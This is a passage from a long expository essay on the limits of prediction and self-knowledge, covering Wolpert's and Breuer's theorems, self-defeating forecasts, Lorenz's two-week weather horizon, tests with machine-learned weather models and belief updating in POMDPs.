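Wolpert proves that the computer can finish a complete description of the universe's state only after that state has passed. If it finished at the moment described, its memory would have to contain the state of the environment and a full copy of the memory's own contents, which would make those contents longer than themselves. The computer could simulate a future state, but that state would also have passed by the time it finished.

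The regress argument therefore doesn't rule out complete descriptions in general. A memory still can't hold a full written copy of its own present contents and anything else, but it might identify those contents without copying them. In the restricted ring, the agent's ten 0s stand for a state of the world that includes those same ten 0s. This takes no extra room, but an agent with ten cells can represent at most 1,024 states of the world this way.

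Wolpert's result also does not help an agent much smaller than its surroundings. He assumes that the environment is finite, that the computer can extend its memory as needed, and that it receives the environment's complete initial state as data. The computer must therefore have room for a description of everything outside it. The agent in the ring would have to fit the values of 90 cells into ten before it could begin.

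## Self-knowledge: measuring and predicting a world that contains the observer

The argument from size compares two finite numbers, the possible states of a memory and the possible states of the world. The argument fails if a memory can hold a quantity with unlimited precision. A pointer that could stop at any exact point on a scale would have infinitely many possible positions, and an observer could store several numbers in one position by interleaving their digits. For example, 0.135 and 0.246 would become 0.123456. In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, the philosopher of physics Thomas Breuer (1995) proves that even an observer with such a memory cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer.

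### Breuer's theorem

The theorem rests on three premises.

1. The observer is a proper part of the system. The state of the whole fixes the observer's state, but at least two states of the whole contain the observer in the same state.
2. The observer's record is a feature of the observer's own state. Whenever the observer is in the same state, the record is the same too.
3. The record and the whole must agree. If a record describes the whole as it is now, the described state has to contain the observer in the very state that makes up the record.

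If two states of the whole, *s*₁ and *s*₂, contain the observer in the same state *r*, the observer can't tell them apart. It would need one record that picks out *s*₁ and a different record that picks out *s*₂. By the third premise, it has to be in state *r* to hold either record correctly, but by the second, an observer in state *r* has only one record.

Suppose the whole consists of an object and a pointer, each with a position. A successful measurement leaves both at 3. The laws also allow a state with the object at 5 and the pointer at 3, so the pointer's position alone cannot distinguish the two states. Interleaving the digits of several numbers to store them in one pointer position does not help, because any code assigns the same meaning to the same position. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) attributes the classical version of the theorem to the observer having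 fewer degrees of freedom (independent quantities) than the whole.

An observer who knows that the measurement went as planned can rule out the second state and conclude that the object is at 3. This does not contradict Breuer, who shows only that an observer can't distinguish *all* the states. Like the counting argument, his theorem leaves open whether an observer might know the actual state, as the agent with ten 0s did in the restricted ring. But it doesn't rely on counting states, so it also covers worlds with infinitely many of them.

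The word "present" also matters. Suppose two states of the ring differ only in cell 12 at step 0. The agent's ten cells are the same in both, so the agent can't tell them apart at that step. By step 2 the difference has reached cell 10, and the agent may then be able to infer from its own state what cell 12 used to hold. The third premise does not prevent this, because a record made at step 2 need not match the agent's state at step 0. But the agent's new state is also compatible with many states of the ring at step 2.

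None of the premises concerns how states change, so the theorem applies to both deterministic and random dynamics. It also applies in quantum theory, where a part's state gives the probabilities for every measurement on that part alone. Suppose the observer's memory is a single quantum bit entangled with an object's bit, and the pair is in either the combination 00 + 11 or 00 − 11. In both cases, any measurement on the memory alone gives its two possible results with equal probability. Only a joint measurement on both bits can distinguish the plus from the minus, and the memory can't carry one out on a pair that includes itself. Breuer concludes that observers can't measure this kind of correlation between themselves and an outside system.

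Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, considers whether observers could establish that their own observations are reliable. In his model, too, the result of an observation is a property of the observer's state. He requires an observer to be able to swap the roles of "yes" and "no", so that it can test for the absence of a property as well as its presence. The observer then tests whether its own observations are perfect. If it correctly reports that they are not, that report was a perfect observation and should have been the opposite. Aerts infers that no observer can perfectly observe its own complete state. A second observer could check the first, but a third would then have to check the second. This result bears on the requirement that an agent be able to tell that its description is correct. Aerts accepts that real observers can be right about many properties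 with high probability, but they can't perfectly confirm this by observing themselves.

### Popper's argument against self-prediction

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a machine can't predict its own future, even if everything in the world follows Newton's laws. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* describes Popper's predictor as a physical machine that knows all the laws of nature and can do any relevant calculation, but is part of the system it has to predict. Popper based the argument on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The argument also has a physical side, because once a second machine has information about the predictor, that machine's behaviour depends on what the predictor does. The predictor must then forecast itself to forecast the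 second machine.

Donald MacKay applied the idea to people in 1967. Suppose Peter's brain is deterministic, and a computer works out from the laws *L* and his brain state *S* that he will do *P*. If Peter reads this prediction on a monitor, his brain state changes to *S*′, and *L* and *S*′ may imply that he will do something else, *P*′. If the computer corrects its prediction and Peter reads the correction, his brain state changes again, and so on.

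At every stage of MacKay's story, the laws and Peter's brain state fix what Peter will do, though he can't find it out by this method. So Popper's result does not imply that the universe itself is indeterministic, although according to Takács, Popper thought it did.

Takács illustrates the problem with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Holton. A box has a red bulb and a blue bulb, one of which will light up at noon. A predictor with perfect knowledge has to press a button by 11:59 if it expects blue and leave the button alone if it expects red. A simple circuit in the box detects whether the button was pressed and lights the bulb the predictor didn't forecast, so the forecast is wrong either way.

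Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers say that three conditions produce this paradox: the predictor is part of the world, the prediction becomes known to the system, and the system acts against it. If any one of these is missing, the paradox disappears. For example, a neighbour could correctly predict how Jacob will vote if the prediction reaches Jacob only after the election.

Victor Gijsbers disagrees, and Takács sides with him. If a system can carry out the same calculation as the predictor, it can work out the prediction and do the opposite, so keeping the prediction secret does not prevent this. This holds whether the predictor is inside the world or outside it. Gijsbers compares this with Alan Turing's proof that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

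The comparison is weaker for forecasts with a deadline, because Turing's proof concerns whether a program will *ever* stop. An outside observer can find out what a deterministic machine will do by noon by running a copy of it up to noon, if they have room for the copy. The machine can't defeat this forecast by simulating itself step by step, because the simulation would not reach noon before noon itself. For the same reason, the bookkeeper outside the ring can forecast the agent's cells without giving the agent a way to defeat the forecast. Rummens and Cuypers are therefore right that the predictor's position matters.

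### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Economists showed in 1954 that a public forecast can be correct even if people react to it. Herbert Simon did so in writing about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) did so in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Their results counter MacKay's regress, which seems to show that a forecast can never fully account for its own influence. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) rejects an earlier version of MacKay's claim as simply wrong, because control theory already deals with predictions that affect what they predict.

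Let *P* be the published forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, in per cent, and let *R*(*P*) be the share she receives after voters have read it. Suppose that her supporters stay at home when they expect her to win easily, so that

*R*(*P*) = 72 − *P*/2.

A forecast of 60 makes the supporters complacent, and the candidate gets 42. If the pollster had published 42 instead, the supporters would have been alarmed and she would have got 51. A forecast of 48 gives 72 − 24 = 48, so it is correct. A value that *R* leaves unchanged is called a *fixed point*. Here the pollster can find it by repeatedly correcting the forecast before publishing it. The forecasts run 60, 42, 51, 46.5, 48.75 and get ever closer to 48, so MacKay's "and so on" does not always rule out a correct forecast.

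A fixed point exists whenever *R* is continuous and its values stay between 0 and 100. At *P* = 0 the result can't be lower than the forecast, and at *P* = 100 it can't be higher. Because *R* has no jumps, the two must be equal at some *P* from 0 to 100. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

The pollster still has to know *R*. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist although no forecaster finds it. There may also be more than one correct forecast. If depositors do whatever they expect other depositors to do, a forecast of a bank run and a forecast of calm would each come true if believed, so the forecaster partly decides what will happen by choosing which one to publish.

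If *R* is not continuous, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose the candidate gets 70 per cent if the forecast is 50 or less, and 40 per cent if it is higher. Then no forecast is correct, because *R* drops from 70 to 40 without ever equalling the forecast. The box with two bulbs is the extreme case, with only two possible forecasts, each of which brings about the other outcome. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, identifies the common core of such impossibility proofs as an operation that changes every possible answer and so has no fixed point.

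The economist Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, argued that most self-defeating forecasts of social events have at least one correct version. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

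The reply shows that people's reactions don't make public forecasting impossible in general, but not that a machine could answer every question about its own future. The machine fails if even one question has no fixed point, and Wolpert proved that such a question always exists.

### Inference devices

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) starts from what observing, predicting, remembering and controlling have in common. In each case, someone prepares an apparatus or a brain to address a question and later gets an answer. The preparation and the answer are both physical events in the world that the question is about.

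Let *U* be the set of possible histories of the universe, each covering all of space and time. An *inference device* consists of two functions on *U*:

- The *setup*, *X*(*u*), is how the device is prepared in history *u*, including the question it is to answer.
- The *conclusion*, *Y*(*u*), is the answer it gives in that history, 1 for "yes" or −1 for "no". Each answer must occur in at least one history.

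Any fact about the world is also a function Γ(*u*) of the history *u*. Suppose Γ has at least two possible values, such as "clear" and "cloudy" for the sky at noon. The device *weakly infers* Γ if, for each value γ, there is a setup *x* such that in every history with that setup, the answer is "yes" exactly when Γ has the value γ. In the example, one setup must guarantee a correct answer to "Will it be clear?", and one must guarantee a correct answer to "Will it be cloudy?"

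Wolpert's smallest example has three histories.

| History | Setup *X* | Conclusion *Y* | Fact Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 1 (yes) | 1 |
| *b* | 2 | −1 (no) | 1 |
| *c* | 1 | −1 (no) | 2 |

Setup 1 leaves histories *a* and *c* possible. The answer is "yes" in *a*, where Γ is 1, and "no" in *c*, where Γ is 2, so this setup correctly answers "Is Γ equal to 1?" Setup 2 leaves only *b*, where Γ is 1 and the answer is "no", which is correct for "Is Γ equal to 2?" The device therefore weakly infers Γ.

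With setup 2, the device always answers "no" without examining anything, and "no" happens to be right in the only history with that setup. This satisfies the definition even if the person using the device had a completely different question in mind, so a device can pass by accident.

Such a low standard makes a positive result nearly worthless. Wolpert proves that in any world with at least three histories, some device infers a given fact, but the proof needs only a device that says "no" in two histories where the fact has different values, with a separate setup for each. Whatever value someone asks about, "no" is correct under one of the two setups. The low standard makes an impossibility result stronger, however. If a device can't give guaranteed correct answers even when lucky ones count, it can't meet any stricter definition of knowledge that also requires those answers.

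### The first demon theorem

Wolpert's first theorem about Laplace's demon is that every inference device fails to infer at least one fact, its own conclusion. To infer it, the device would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is your answer 'no'?" Neither answer can be correct, because "yes" would mean that its answer is "no", and "no" would mean that it isn't.

The question can look like an ordinary one about the future. Suppose the device gives its answer at 11 o'clock, and the laws are deterministic and never take two different states to the same state. Let *V* be the set of all states at 11 in which the device answers "yes", and let *V*′ be the set of states that these become by noon. Someone asks the device whether the world will be outside *V*′ at noon. If it answers "yes", the world is in *V* at 11 and will be in *V*′ at noon, so the answer is wrong. If it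 answers "no", the world is outside *V* at 11 and will be outside *V*′ at noon, so that answer is wrong too.

The proof does not depend on any limits on energy, signals or calculation. It would hold in a small classical world without chaos, for a device that can compute anything instantly and receive signals faster than light, even if the device gave its answer after noon. Wolpert notes that someone could even load the correct value into the device beforehand without making its conclusion reliable. Adding a second demon to answer the questions that defeat the first, and a supervisor to choose between them, would not help, because all three form one larger device with its own conclusion, and the proof applies to that device too.

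The theorem limits the demon's knowledge less than this suggests. The device correctly answers the opposite question, "Is your answer 'yes'?", whether it says yes or no. It fails only because weak inference requires it to answer both versions correctly. Wolpert defends this requirement by arguing that someone who really knows a fact can answer any question about it. He contrasts such a person with a rock on the Moon, whose temperature depends on whether it is in sunlight but which can't answer questions about sunlight.

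This is a reasonable test of knowledge, but an agent can fail it on one question and still have the information. Suppose a machine with a screen and an answer light is asked, "Is your answer 'no'?" If the light shows "no", the answer is wrong, but the screen can still correctly report what the light shows. So the theorem rules out a device that is guaranteed to answer every yes-or-no question about the world correctly, but not a memory that contains a complete and correct description of the world.

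Under Wolpert's theorem, the fact that a weather computer cannot predict correctly is about the computer's own output. Whether it will be cloudy at noon normally does not depend on what the computer answers at 11, and the theorem does not prevent the computer from predicting that correctly every time. Wolpert says the limits are often irrelevant, because people usually want a device to infer certain facts, not every possible one. In Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says it "always seemed pretty obvious to me" that being part of the universe limits one's predictions about it. He doubts that Laplace would have disagreed.

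### The second demon theorem

A second device may easily answer the question that the first cannot, by watching the first and correctly reporting its answer. Wolpert's second theorem limits how far two devices can do this for each other.

He calls two devices *distinguishable* if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. One device infers another if it weakly infers the other's conclusion. According to the theorem, at most one of two distinguishable devices can infer the other.

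Suppose that Alice and Bob could.

1. Bob infers Alice's conclusion, so he has a setup that correctly answers "Is Alice's answer 'yes'?" With this setup, his answer is always the same as hers.
2. Alice infers Bob's conclusion, so she has a setup that correctly answers "Is Bob's answer 'no'?" With this setup, her answer is always the opposite of his.
3. The devices are distinguishable, so in some history both setups occur together. In that history the two answers would have to be the same and opposite, which is impossible.

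Wolpert also illustrates the theorem with a grid in which each square is one possible history. Bob's setup determines the row and Alice's determines the column. In each square, their answers are either the same or opposite.

| | Alice's setup 1 | Alice's setup 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's setup 1 | Same | Same |
| Bob's setup 2 | Opposite | Opposite |

Bob can infer Alice's answer because one of his rows contains only "same" and another only "opposite". To infer his, Alice would need a column with only "same" and another with only "opposite". But in a grid of any size, every column crosses both of those rows, so it contains at least one "same" and one "opposite".

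In this theorem, Alice's question is about Bob, a separate physical system that she might study as closely as she likes, whereas the first theorem depends on asking a device about itself. In any group of mutually distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the others. The same reasoning applies to observation and memory, again without assuming anything about the laws of physics.

This result holds only if the devices are distinguishable. If a single switch sets up both devices, so that their answers always agree in one switch position and always differ in the other, each device infers the other. People who choose their questions separately do not have such a switch. Two forecasting centres could both predict every storm correctly, but they could not both be guaranteed to answer every question about each other's forecasts correctly.

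## Prediction: what missing information costs a forecast

Real forecasts usually fail for more ordinary reasons than those in Wolpert's theorems. The forecaster may not know the present state, because some of it lies outside the past light cone or because the sensors are too few or too crude. The dynamics may involve chance, so even a known state has several possible futures. Or the forecaster's model of the dynamics may be wrong.

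### A source with two hidden states

Suppose a machine has two hidden states, 0 and 1. At each step it switches to the other state with probability 0.1. A sensor then reads the current state correctly with probability 0.8.

A forecaster who knows the present state should predict that the next reading will match it. It will match if the machine stays put and the sensor is right, or if the machine switches and the sensor is wrong. The forecast is therefore correct with probability

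0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

The other 26% of forecasts fail because of chance in the machine or the sensor. The forecaster could not prevent these failures by learning more about the present.

Now suppose the forecaster initially thought both states equally likely and has seen one reading, a 1. By Bayes' rule, the machine is in state 1 with probability 0.8. It will be in state 1 after the next step with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the next reading will be a 1 with probability 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. Not knowing the state lowers the success rate from 74% to 64.4%.

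A wrong model does a different kind of damage. A forecaster who knows the state but believes that the machine stays put 99% of the time will make the same predictions as before and be right 74% of the time, while expecting to be right 79.4% of the time. One who believes that the machine usually switches will predict the opposite reading and be right only 26% of the time. (What happens when the truth is not among the possibilities a forecaster considers belongs with misspecification.)

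### Why memory helps

Older readings are useless to anyone who knows the machine's present state. To anyone else they are evidence about it.

| Readings so far, oldest first | Probability that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.4% |
| 0, 1 | 54.0% |
| 1, 1 | 70.1% |
| 0, 1, 1 | 66.3% |
| 1, 1, 1 | 71.7% |
| 1, 1, 0 | 52.8% |
| An endless run of 1s | 72.3% |

The forecasts after 0, 1 and after 1, 1 differ by 16 percentage points, even though the latest reading is the same. When the last two readings are both 1s, changing the one before them still shifts the forecast by five points. The effect of a reading shrinks with age but never disappears, so no fixed number of recent readings contains everything relevant. After 1, 1, 0, the two older readings outweigh the latest, and 1 is still the better guess. A forecaster who remembers three readings guesses correctly 65.5% of the time on average,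 compared with 64.4% for one who remembers only the last. Even after an endless run of 1s, the forecast probability of another 1 stays below 74%, because the machine may have just switched.

The forecaster doesn't have to store all the readings, because the current probability of state 1 summarises them. The Mori–Zwanzig formalism in physics is a general treatment of the same effect, in which memory and random terms replace the variables that a model leaves out. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests the formalism as a starting point for representing the fast, small-scale motions missing from the data that train AI weather models.

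### How far ahead a better measurement reaches

In the two-state machine, a forecaster is either right or wrong about the present state. The state of the atmosphere consists of quantities such as temperature and wind, which a forecaster can know approximately, so the question is how long a forecast based on approximate values stays good enough. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1975) wrote that if observations can't show which of several starting states is the true one, there is no basis for saying which of the later states will follow.

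In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially on average. If an error grows in proportion to e^(λ*t*), where λ is the growth rate and *t* is time, it reaches the largest error the forecaster can tolerate after a time

*T* = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error).

Suppose errors double every two days, so that λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day, and the forecaster can tolerate an error of 5 degrees. An initial error of 0.5 degrees reaches that size after 6.6 days. An initial error of 0.05 degrees takes 13.3 days, and one of 0.005 degrees takes 19.9. Each tenfold reduction in the initial error therefore extends the forecast by about 6.6 days. The required precision becomes hard to achieve, since a forecast 100 days ahead needs an initial error about 10¹⁵ times smaller than the tolerance, but under this formula a small enough initial error allows a forecast of any length.

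Errors don't always grow so regularly. If the bookkeeper's record of the ring has one wrong entry at step 0, the forecast for step 45 has 16 wrong entries, but the forecast for step 64 has only two. The growth rate of errors in the atmosphere also varies from one starting state to another.

### Lorenz's finite horizon

Lorenz's best-known model of chaos, from 1963, has three variables and can be forecast as far ahead as anyone likes if the initial error is small enough. In 1969 he argued that the atmosphere is much less predictable. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains his argument. Errors in the position and strength of a cyclone double about every three days. Errors in the clouds within it double faster, and errors in the eddies within those clouds double faster still. The equations of fluid motion connect all these scales, so an error in an eddy eventually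 affects the cyclone.

Palmer illustrates the consequence with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes, treats the air in each box as uniform and forecasts cyclones seven days ahead. Suppose the observations are perfect, so that errors come only from what happens inside the boxes. A bigger computer then allows boxes half the size. The remaining errors are on smaller scales, where they double twice as fast, so the improvement adds only half of seven days. The next halving adds a quarter, and so on:

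7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ...) = 14 days.

No number of improvements would take the forecast past two weeks.

The factor of one half is only an illustration. In a scaling argument from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2017), the actual factor depends on how the wind's kinetic energy is distributed over motions of different sizes. The wavenumber *k* is larger for smaller motions, and *E*(*k*) is the kinetic energy at that wavenumber. An error takes a time proportional to *k*^(−3/2) *E*(*k*)^(−1/2) to spread to motions twice as large. If *E*(*k*) is proportional to *k*^(−*p*), each halving of size multiplies this time by 2^(−(3−*p*)/2).

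- If *p* is 5/3, the factor is 0.63. The times add up to 2.7 times the first one, so the horizon is finite.
- If *p* is 3, the factor is 1. Every halving buys the same extra time, as in the exponential formula, and there is no horizon.

Selz and Craig (2026) report in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that the observed value in the atmosphere changes from 3 to 5/3 at scales of about 400 kilometres. Any limit would therefore come from the small motions.

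Lorenz's argument for a finite forecast horizon is not a proof. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* identifies the main objection, which is that Lorenz used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for turbulence with the 5/3 spectrum. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the finite horizon is a rigorous property of the equations of fluid motion. If it is, any initial error, however small, would ruin a forecast within the same finite time, though an error of exactly zero would still allow a perfect forecast because the equations are deterministic.

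For an observer inside the atmosphere, the difference between an unknown state and chance then matters little in practice. Lorenz described such flows as "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". Forecasters first added random terms for unresolved processes to a weather forecasting model in 1999, and Palmer reports that most weather models now have them.

### Estimating the state of the atmosphere

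Weather forecasters can't observe every parcel of air. According to Palmer, observations are typically a few tens of kilometres apart, while the best global models in 2024 used boxes about 10 kilometres wide. To fill the gaps, forecasters take a recent forecast as a first guess and correct it with new observations, a procedure called *data assimilation*. In one widely used version, 4D-Var, a computer searches for the starting state whose forecast best fits the observations over a period of time. The resulting estimate, called an *analysis*, is accurate for weather systems thousands of kilometres across, but on scales of a kilometre its errors are almost as large as they can be.

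Many starting states fit the observations about equally well, so forecasters typically run about 50 forecasts, each from a slightly different starting state. If the forecasts stay close together, the atmosphere is in a predictable state. If they spread out, forecasters can still give probabilities. Palmer describes relief agencies that send food, medicine and shelter before a storm arrives if its forecast probability exceeds a threshold they chose in advance.

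In slides for an ECMWF workshop, George Craig estimates how much each kind of missing information costs. He counts a forecast as useful until its error energy reaches half the level at which it stops growing. By this measure:

| Forecast | Useful for |
|---|---|
| ECMWF's actual model and analysis | 7 days |
| A perfect model with the same errors in the analysis | 8.5 days |
| A perfect model with about a tenth of those errors | 13 days |

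The imperfect model shortens the forecast range by 1.5 days, and the imperfectly known initial state shortens it by another 4.5. Reducing the initial errors further would add almost nothing to the range, because fast-growing small-scale errors would then limit the forecast.

Craig attributes only about a quarter of the improvement in ECMWF's forecasts between 2002 and 2018 to better observations. The forecasts gained 1.1 days of skill over that period, while forecasts rerun from later analyses of the same period gained 0.3 days.

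The two-week limit is older than Lorenz's 1969 argument. It comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere. Later simulations with more detailed physics moved the limit only a little, to about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics. Physics World describes one much higher estimate of the limit, around 129 days, from work at the University of Miami and a research institute linked to the US weather agency NOAA.

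### A test with machine-learned models

Since 2022, researchers have trained neural networks on roughly 40 years of past analyses to calculate the atmosphere's state, usually 6 to 24 hours ahead, from its present state. To forecast further ahead, they feed the result back in as the new present state. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to early September 2026, Google DeepMind's model forecast the tracks of the season's hurricanes better than the US National Hurricane Center did. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says the improvement could provide an extra day of warning.

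These networks also allow a new test of the two-week limit. They make it much easier than conventional models do to calculate how a small change to any number in the starting state would affect the error of the whole forecast. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used this calculation to look for starting states that would have produced good forecasts, working with GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, and ERA5, a detailed reconstruction of past weather.

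1. They started GraphCast from the ERA5 state for a date in 2020 and ran a two-day forecast.
2. They compared each step of the forecast with what ERA5 recorded for that time.
3. They adjusted the starting state to reduce the total error, and repeated this many times.
4. They lengthened the forecast by three days and adjusted again, up to a limit of 14 days.

They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of the year. Ten days ahead, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error than the originals on average, and never less than a 77% improvement. For 61 of the dates, they calculated with higher precision and extended the procedure to 32 days. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard, which requires a correlation of at least 0.6 between the forecast and actual departures from the usual weather for the season. Some skill was detectable until day 33.

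Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the weather being forecast. Vonich and Hakim present them as proof that such starting states exist. The adjustments were about as large as the errors forecasters expect in an analysis. On average, they strengthened the circulation of air between the equator and the subtropics, which other evidence suggests is too weak in ERA5. But adding this average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%, so nearly all the improvement came from changes specific to each date.

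Adjustments that brought the starting states closer to the truth should also help other models, so Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a network with a different design. They reduced the error of four-day forecasts by 21% in Pangu-Weather, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some of this gap may arise because Pangu-Weather can use only one of the two moments that make up GraphCast's starting state. The rest suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's faults.

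### Models without the butterfly effect

The main objection is that machine-learned models may lack the process that limits real forecasts. Selz and Craig compared six of these models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with ICON, a conventional model based on the equations of physics. They started each model from five states that differed by only a thousandth of the usual uncertainty in estimates of the atmosphere's current state.

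In the most detailed version of ICON, the energy of these differences grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where it was raining. It then doubled only about once a day. When Selz and Craig tried smaller and smaller initial errors in coarser versions of ICON, the useful length of the forecast levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

None of the machine-learned models behaved like this in a physically consistent way. In some, including Pangu-Weather, tiny errors grew no faster than large ones, so a more accurate starting state would always allow a longer forecast. In others, including GraphCast, tiny errors did grow quickly at first, but they grew evenly over the globe instead of following the rain. Selz and Craig trace this early growth to numerical noise. In two of the models, it vanished when they ran the same calculation on a different type of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy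 Cascade* (2026) found a similar weakness in four models built to forecast probabilities.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced the missing error growth to the training data. They trained networks of the same design on different selections of data from a simple system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks that received only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but did not show the fast growth of small errors. Networks that received all the data showed this growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather. The version with a 24-hour time step gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the 1-hour version, whose errors grew much faster, was useful for only 2 days.

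Their explanation is that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small motions on large ones without picking up the errors that small motions produce. A network trained to run the weather backwards supports this. It stayed skilful for 6.5 days into the past, whereas a conventional model run backwards soon fails because reversing friction and mixing makes small errors grow rapidly. The network had learned a smoother and more reversible system than the atmosphere.

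This weakens any claim about the real atmosphere's limit that rests on how errors grow inside such a network. Vonich and Hakim (2025) also checked their forecasts against a record of actual weather, so their result does not rest on that alone. They proposed that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly. Durran and Gingrich (2014) offer some support. In their simulations of two winter storms, large-scale errors dominated, and they concluded that such errors may often limit regional forecasts. But those errors were of ordinary size. Selz and Craig agree that error growth at large scales dominates at present, and expect small scales to dominate only when initial errors fall to about a tenth of today's. Evidence from ordinary forecasts therefore can't settle whether the forecast horizon is finite.

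### Was it the state or the model?

A wrong starting state can still produce a good forecast if its errors cancel the model's errors. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tested for this by reversing their earlier experiment. For 36 dates in 2017, they kept the ERA5 starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast separately for each date so that its forecast would match the weather that followed.

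Changing the model instead of the state worked about as well. Adjusting 90,112 numbers reduced the error ten days ahead by 86%, and adjusting just 1,536 reduced it by 71%. Over the whole ten days, changing only the state reduced the forecast error by 79%, changing only the model by 76%, and changing both by 80%. An accurate ten-day forecast therefore gives little indication of whether the state or the model needed correcting.

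They then used Pangu-Weather as a check. A change to the starting state counted only if it improved the forecasts of both models, and any other improvement had to come from changes to GraphCast. Under this rule, changes to the state alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31%, compared with 79% without the rule. They reduced Pangu-Weather's error by 21%, compared with 14% without it. The states that met the rule are better candidates for the true state of the atmosphere, although both models learned from ERA5 and might share its errors.

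Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result is evidence for a longer limit, because they can't tell where a meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins. An overfitted adjustment reproduces one sequence of weather without describing anything real. That is a serious concern when the method can adjust millions of numbers and the outcome is already known. Their experiments leave the two-week limit open to challenge but have not refuted it.

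The dispute matters little for forecasts made today. The analyses that forecasts start from still contain errors about ten times too large for the butterfly effect to dominate, and Selz and Craig find no sign that machine-learned models make worse everyday forecasts because they lack the effect. They say its absence might matter in rare situations, such as heavy thunderstorms over North America, which can spoil forecasts far downstream.

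## Planning with probabilities over hidden states

To decide whether to send supplies ahead of a storm, relief agencies need its probability and an idea of what it would cost to act or to wait. The standard mathematical model of such decisions is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It has six parts:

- the possible states of the world
- the actions the agent can take
- the dynamics, T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* takes the world from state *s* to state *s*′
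- the reward the agent gets for each action in each state
- the observations the agent can make
- the sensor model, O(*o* | *s*′, *a*), the probability of observation *o* after action *a* has led to state *s*′.

The agent knows all six but doesn't know which state the world is in. It tries to collect as much reward as possible on average, either over a fixed number of steps (a *finite horizon*) or forever (an *infinite horizon*). Later rewards usually count for less. The engineer Karl Johan Åström began this line of work in 1965, according to *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

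Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, connected planning with probabilities over hidden states to research on artificial intelligence. Their first example is a robot lost in an office building. It may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. A belief state can represent this uncertainty by giving each possible location its own probability, whereas an estimate with a margin of error can't, because it would be centred on the floors in between.

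### Updating a belief after acting

Bayes' rule, as applied to the ring, revised probabilities about a fixed moment. An agent that acts must also allow for the change its action has made. If *b* is its belief before action *a* and *b*′ is its belief after observation *o*, then

*b*′(*s*′) = O(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σₛ T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) / P(*o* | *b*, *a*).

The sum over all the old states *s* applies the dynamics to the old probabilities. Multiplying by O corrects the result for the observation, and dividing by the observation's overall probability makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

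Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. When the agent tries to move east, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and moves west with probability 0.1. If a wall blocks the way, it stays where it is. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three identical squares. It tries to move east twice and doesn't see the goal either time.

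| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Goal | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% | 33.3% |
| After one move | 10.0% | 45.0% | 0% | 45.0% |
| After two moves | 10.0% | 16.4% | 0% | 73.6% |

The first move had a one-third chance of reaching the goal. The agent doesn't see the goal, so it rules out that outcome and divides the other probabilities by two thirds. For square 4 this gives (⅓ × 0.9) / ⅔ = 0.45. After the second move the agent is fairly confident that it is in square 4, although all the squares it has seen look the same.

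For a system like the cart on its track, with linear dynamics and noise that follows a bell curve, the belief can also be a bell curve. Five numbers describe it: estimates of position and velocity, the uncertainty in each, and how strongly the two errors are correlated. The *Kalman filter* updates these numbers with each noisy reading, so it uses every reading without storing any of them.

### Why the belief is all the history a planner needs

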